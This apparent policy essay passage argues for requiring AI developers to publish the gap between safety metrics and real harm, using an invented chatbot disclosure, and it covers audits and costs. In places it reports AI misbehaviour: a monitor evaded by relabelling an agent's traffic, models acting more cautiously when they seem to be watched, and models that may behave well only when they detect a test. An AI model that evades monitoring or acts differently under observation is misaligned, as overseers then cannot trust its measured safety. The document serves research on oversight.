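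The forecasts would reveal sampling error and distribution shift, and the relabelling would show how far the judge differs from human opinion, but neither would measure how many injuries occurred.

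## The case for and against requiring publication

Drug regulators and bank supervisors set conditions on the use of surrogate measures. A similar rule could let AI developers choose their safety metrics but require them to publish, with each result, what they know about the gap between the metric and actual harm.

### The proposal

A developer that publishes a headline safety number would have to publish six things with it:

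1. the definition of the surrogate, including where the test cases come from, what counts as a failure and how many attempts each case gets
2. the sample size and a confidence interval
3. the judge's error rates against human labels, and how often the people disagreed
4. the distribution shift that the developer assumed, and any that it tested
5. any bound on part of the gap, with its assumptions
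6. a list of what the developer did not measure.

A developer that has never compared its judge with people could write "not measured", but it could not leave the line out.

No one seems to have argued for exactly this duty. The closest proposal is a voluntary checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), for reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It includes the number of test items, the uncertainty in the results, and whether the developer compared its automated grader with people or with another automated grader. A comparison with another automated grader is weaker evidence, since the two can share blind spots. The checklist has no separate item for the difference between test and use. Fiedler recommends publishing an automated grader's error rates as good research practice, not as a legal duty. Existing laws concentrate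 on safety frameworks, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as the focus of an emerging consensus among US states and other governments.

### A model disclosure for one metric

Suppose a company announces that its new chatbot gives unsafe replies to 2.0% of health questions. With invented numbers, the full disclosure might look like this:

| Item | Published entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | A judge model labels a reply unsafe if following it could injure the user. The chatbot answers each question once. |
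| Sample and interval | 10,000 random English-language health questions from March. 95% interval: 1.7–2.3%. |
| Judge against people | The judge flagged 120 of 200 replies that nurses called harmful (60%) and 4 of 1,000 that they called harmless (0.4%). The harmful replies came from adversarial tests of this chatbot. Two nurses labelled each reply and disagreed on 9%; a third decided. Corrected rate: 2.7%, with a 95% interval of 1.8–3.5%. |
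| Shift | Assumed: users keep asking similar questions. Tested: the judge flagged 2.6% of replies to 10,000 questions from July. |
| Bound | Nurses would call at most 4.5% of replies harmful, if the total variation distance between tested and actual conversations is at most 0.01. The company has not verified this distance. |
| Not measured | Injuries, other languages, long conversations, harm that nurses overlook, and whether the chatbot recognized the test. |

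The corrected rate is (2.0 − 0.4)/(60 − 0.4) = 2.7%, so the judge's mistakes make the chatbot look safer than it is. The correction also makes the interval nearly three times as wide.

The bound adds the permitted distance of 0.01 (1 percentage point) to the upper limit of 3.5%, just as the conformal bound adds it to the permitted error rate. But the share of flagged replies rose by 0.6 points between March and July, which suggests the distance is already at least 0.006. A reader who sees both entries has reason to doubt the company's assumption.

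The least reliable entry is the judge's 60% detection rate, because it comes from adversarial tests. If the judge detects only 40% of harmful replies in ordinary conversations, the corrected rate is 4.0%, outside the published interval. Readers can do this calculation only because the company disclosed where the harmful replies came from.

### Full public disclosure

McCaslin and colleagues argue that detailed public reports help governments and outside experts avoid both too much caution and too little. They point to companies that misled the public with their own safety evidence. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

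Developers already share many details with selected organizations, such as national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The argument for publishing those details is that a wider range of experts could find mistakes and improve the methods. Outside researchers, for example, used figures published by Canadian banks to show that the banks were overstating their risk.

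Transparency in general has broad support. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the policy researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball in favour of it. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposes that developers publish summaries of their tests and results, with redactions where publication could compromise safety or security. None of this is specific support for publishing a judge's error rates.

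The case for requiring publication is that companies otherwise choose what to reveal. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) summarizes research which found that makers of healthy products tended to disclose nutrition information voluntarily, while makers of unhealthy ones often didn't. Mandatory labels changed what people bought and left consumers better off. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) cites a 2025 index in which AI developers averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency, and scores among flagship developers fell 9 points in a year. The comparison with food is limited because a laboratory can measure the sugar in a cereal far more reliably than anyone can measure the harm a chatbot causes.

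### Disclosure to auditors and regulators only

Even a complete table will miss some faults. In March 2026, a staff member at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes one of the flaws METR found. The system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and changing a single setting gave an agent's traffic a different label. A published error rate for the monitor would have covered only the traffic that reached it.

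An auditor inside the company can also read sensitive transcripts and question staff, without giving attackers or competitors the same information. This is the best argument for confidential disclosure, but the main advocates of embedded auditors do not want them to replace publication. Charnock and colleagues consider publishing nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, and warn that a statement alone could create a false sense of security. FAR.AI's *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* also combines compulsory disclosure to approved government bodies with minimum standards for public reports.

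On September 18, 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations set out conditions for such audits in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, who include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want auditors to have:

- editorial control, with no significant commercial ties to AI companies and no payment that depends on the findings
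- colleagues from several organizations with different expertise, who can publish their disagreements
- the right to publish findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process
- protection from retaliation, and funding that survives an unflattering report
- the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

The letter calls embedded evaluation a complement to greater public transparency. Several signatories lead organizations that could do this work, so they stand to benefit from demand for it. The letter's conditions would still limit companies' ability to choose friendly auditors.

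Critics doubt that the conditions are enough. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls working alongside a company's staff a recipe for "cultural capture". The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, objects to Anthropic's plan to reserve the right to redact sensitive information, even though the company promised not to remove findings for being unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating auditors and making them wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed. One drawback of rotation is that each new auditor has to learn the company's systems.

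An auditor's presence may also change the model's behaviour. Krywko reports that the AI research organization Transluce gave models identical tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. The effects were small on average, but an auditor using a company laptop could see better behaviour than the public does.

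### Voluntary standards

Supporters of voluntary standards can argue that a law would lock in methods before anyone knows which ones work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current measurement of AI risk as generally lacking standardization, repeatability and precision. McCaslin and colleagues label their checklist version 1 because they expect to revise it, and a statute would be harder to revise.

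This is a good argument against prescribing a particular benchmark or formula, but a weaker one against the six-part disclosure, which prescribes questions and leaves the methods open. Martino Lena proposes a similar compromise for the EU. Regulators would keep a public list of the points at which developers make value judgments, such as what counts as harmful, and companies would have to explain their decision at each point. Companies could still choose freely, but outsiders could compare their choices.

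For now, the US government relies on self-regulation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. This voluntary approach has not been very transparent. In August 2026, the administration finalized a voluntary framework for testing models but did not release it publicly at the time, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

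### Rejecting the numbers as false precision

The most radical objection is that the disclosure quantifies the parts of the gap that are easy to measure and omits the largest part. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) points out that all evaluation assumes a model's behaviour in tests is informative about its behaviour in use. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its failure rate in use could be anything up to 100%. Publishing a corrected rate of 2.7% with an uncertainty interval might then do more harm than publishing no number, because readers would trust it.

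*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) supports quantifying AI risk but warns that people give too much weight to numbers, especially ones that look precise. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering for claims that nobody can verify, and that they are making decisions about acceptable risk that democratic institutions should make.

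Neither paper argues against publishing measurements. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who thought a technologist's job in a democracy was to quantify risks and leave the decision to society. To decide, society needs the numbers in a unit it can use. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. The invented chatbot's 2.7% can't be compared with such a limit because nobody knows how many of the unsafe replies lead to a death.

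Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, begin with the same lack of knowledge but reach the opposite conclusion. They reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025. None of the five provided for estimating probabilities. Collman and colleagues object to wording that treats a test result as a fact about the model. When a company calls its safeguards appropriate, for example, they insert "we believe". They also criticize companies for treating a model's measured ability as an upper limit on what it can do, when it is only a lower limit.

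Advocates of disclosure want each company to estimate its total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, the likelihood of false alarms and misses in its tests, and the risk it is willing to accept, and to explain each estimate. They accept guesses if the company updates them. They would prefer publication, but would settle for closed sessions with auditors and regulators who have the power to halt dangerous research. Disclosure is largely meant to let critics challenge the estimates, which they cannot do if a company keeps them to itself.

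Collman and colleagues believe that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, but their criticism of the frameworks doesn't depend on that belief. Companies have since revised the frameworks in their review. A separate review from December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found a similar problem. It scored one company's framework 10% on expressing its risk tolerance partly in numbers and 0% on expressing it fully in numbers.

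The false-precision objection applies even more strongly to current practice, which lets a company publish the 2.0% without listing what it didn't measure. But the objection is a good reason to keep measured rates, bounds that depend on assumptions, and guesses visibly separate. For example, a company's guess about how its model behaves when it detects no signs of a test should not appear with a decimal point next to a rate measured from 10,000 replies.

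### Bounds that say too little or assume too much

A vacuous bound can be informative. Lamb and colleagues calculated an error bound of 100% for judges with ordinary fine-tuning, which showed that the theory offered no assurance about those judges. Such a bound misleads mainly when a company calls its system "certified" without giving the number. It can also make the company that publishes it look worse than a rival that publishes no bound. To fix both problems, each bound should appear next to what readers would know without it, and companies without a bound should have to write "none".

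A tight bound that rests on a convenient assumption is more dangerous. In the model disclosure, the company chose the distance of 0.01 itself. The bound would have been 3.6% with a distance of 0.001 and 33.5% with 0.3. The company could instead report how large a shift would bring the bound to a limit set by someone else. For a limit of 5%, that shift is a distance of 0.015. Readers could then judge whether a shift that small is likely, and the July results suggest that a larger one is quite possible.

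### Easy calibration sets

A developer can also lower the corrected rate by choosing which replies people label. Suppose the judge catches 95% of blatantly dangerous replies and 40% of subtle ones. If the developer tests it only on blatant cases, the corrected rate falls from 2.7% to 1.7%, below the headline rate. The correction would be wrong for ordinary use even though every figure in the disclosure was accurate.

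*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, has fields that make selective reporting harder. Developers report whether they ran a test on earlier versions without publishing the result, and how they guard against selective reporting. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of a confidential test plan. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing the document changes the code. If a developer publishes the hash before the test and later shows an auditor the plan, the auditor can confirm that the developer did not rewrite it in between.

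A company that registers a hash of its test plan can still plan an easy test. It can also register ten plans and reveal only the most flattering one, unless it has to account for every hash. A stronger remedy is for an auditor to draw the calibration cases at random from the company's logs after the company has finalized the model and the judge. A regulator could also prescribe a common calibration set, but it would have to keep the set secret and replace it regularly, or developers would train on it.

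### Information for attackers

Most of the disclosure consists of totals, which have limited use to an attacker. An attacker can't tell from an overall detection rate of 60% which replies the judge misses, and the judge used in testing may not be the filter that protects the live system. A breakdown by type of request is riskier, because it could show attackers which category is weakest. The attacks that Cullen and colleagues improved with robustness certificates relied on a certificate for every input rather than summary figures.

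McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer omit sensitive details from the public report if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government safety institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* usefully adds that researchers who can't safely release their evidence should disclose it under controls and make a narrower claim. A company could similarly publish totals immediately and give the breakdown to auditors, then publish the breakdown once the company has fixed any weakness the breakdown reveals or a deadline has passed.

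Tiered release works only if the company can't use security as an excuse to hide bad results. *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases* suggests that each company publish a narrow redaction policy and follow it. Recent practice has been looser. When METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the terms let OpenAI redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the engagement, according to Charnock and colleagues. A broader METR report did not mark each place where it omitted supporting context. At a minimum, auditors should mark every redaction and state whether it affects their conclusions.

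### Choosing not to know

A duty to publish bad news can discourage companies from looking for it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses this effect in a model where companies can pay to learn how dangerous their products are.

In a simplified example, checking a judge against human labels costs a company $1 million and is equally likely to produce good or bad news. Compared with publishing nothing, publishing good news would earn the company $3 million and publishing bad news would cost it $2 million. If the company may hide bad news, the check is worth $1.5 million on average, which is more than it costs, so the company runs it. If the company must publish either result, the check is worth only $0.5 million, so the company doesn't run it.

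In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers are suspicious of a silent company but don't assume the worst, because it may be silent out of ignorance. Either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can therefore be better for society. Compulsory disclosure makes better use of what companies know but gives them less reason to find out. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994) used an earlier model and favoured compulsory disclosure for sellers. Theory alone doesn't settle which rule is better, and both models are about ordinary sales, not AI.

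The best reply is to apply the duty to any company that makes a safety claim, whatever method it used. A company that advertises a 2.0% unsafe rate would have to fill in the line on human labels even if it had not run the check. In that case it would have to write "not measured" next to the rate, so readers could distinguish a skipped check from a clean result.

The company could still avoid the duty by replacing the number with a phrase such as "our safest model yet". To prevent this, a regulator would have to require a few numbers from every large developer, such as the rate of harmful replies in a random sample of traffic that people have checked. Polinsky and Shavell agree that the disincentive disappears if the government can perfectly regulate what companies find out. In practice, regulators know too little to do this well. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound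 rider, but not with a heavier one. A few compulsory AI tests would leave similar gaps, so each developer's list of what it did not measure would still be necessary.

### Comparing companies

Two safety rates with the same name can measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example from jailbreak research. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one against the same chatbot. But they counted theirs as successful if it worked at least once in 392 attempts, and gave the older method a single attempt. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in that many attempts.

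The definition in the disclosure would reveal such a difference. The judge's error rates would reveal another, which Chouldechova and colleagues describe. In their example, two systems both fail 50% of the time and a judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens, for instance, if the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and 90% of the second's, with false positive rates of 16% and 30%. A reader can correct both measured rates to 50% with these four figures, but not with the judge's accuracy alone.

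The error rates have to come from each system's own replies, as Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen showed. Correction also can't make up for poorly chosen test cases. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from another research team's benchmark. They judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would plainly be allowed.

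The duty to publish would therefore not produce a reliable ranking of companies. A reliable ranking would require an outside organization to run the same test on every system, with the same instructions for the human labellers. The disclosures would still help readers follow one company over time and see when a comparison between companies is unsound.

### The price of human labels

The model disclosure requires two labels for each of 1,200 replies. If nurses earn $60 an hour and take five minutes per label, the 2,400 labels cost $12,000. A company with 20 such metrics and five releases a year would spend $1.2 million annually, which is about 0.24% of revenue for a developer at California's threshold of $500 million a year. With doctors at $240 an hour and ten minutes per label, the total would be $9.6 million, or almost 2%.

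Better evidence costs more to collect. At the corrected harm rate of 2.7%, nurses would have to read about 7,400 replies from ordinary conversations, rather than adversarial tests, to find 200 harmful ones. Labelling each reply twice would cost $74,000 for one metric. Rare harms are the most expensive to measure. Labelling the 65,000 random replies needed to rule out a rate of 4.6 per 100,000 would cost $325,000, even with one nurse per reply.

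Lee and colleagues describe a correction that uses a judge's error rates. Developers could save money by reusing those rates for new models, but Fiedler points out that checking whether the rates carry over requires some human labels for each model, which reduces the saving.

Smaller companies could be exempt, as they are from most of California's law, or they could make only the claims they can afford to test. For example, a company that labels only 3,000 random replies and finds none harmful can still report with 95% confidence that people would call fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its replies harmful.
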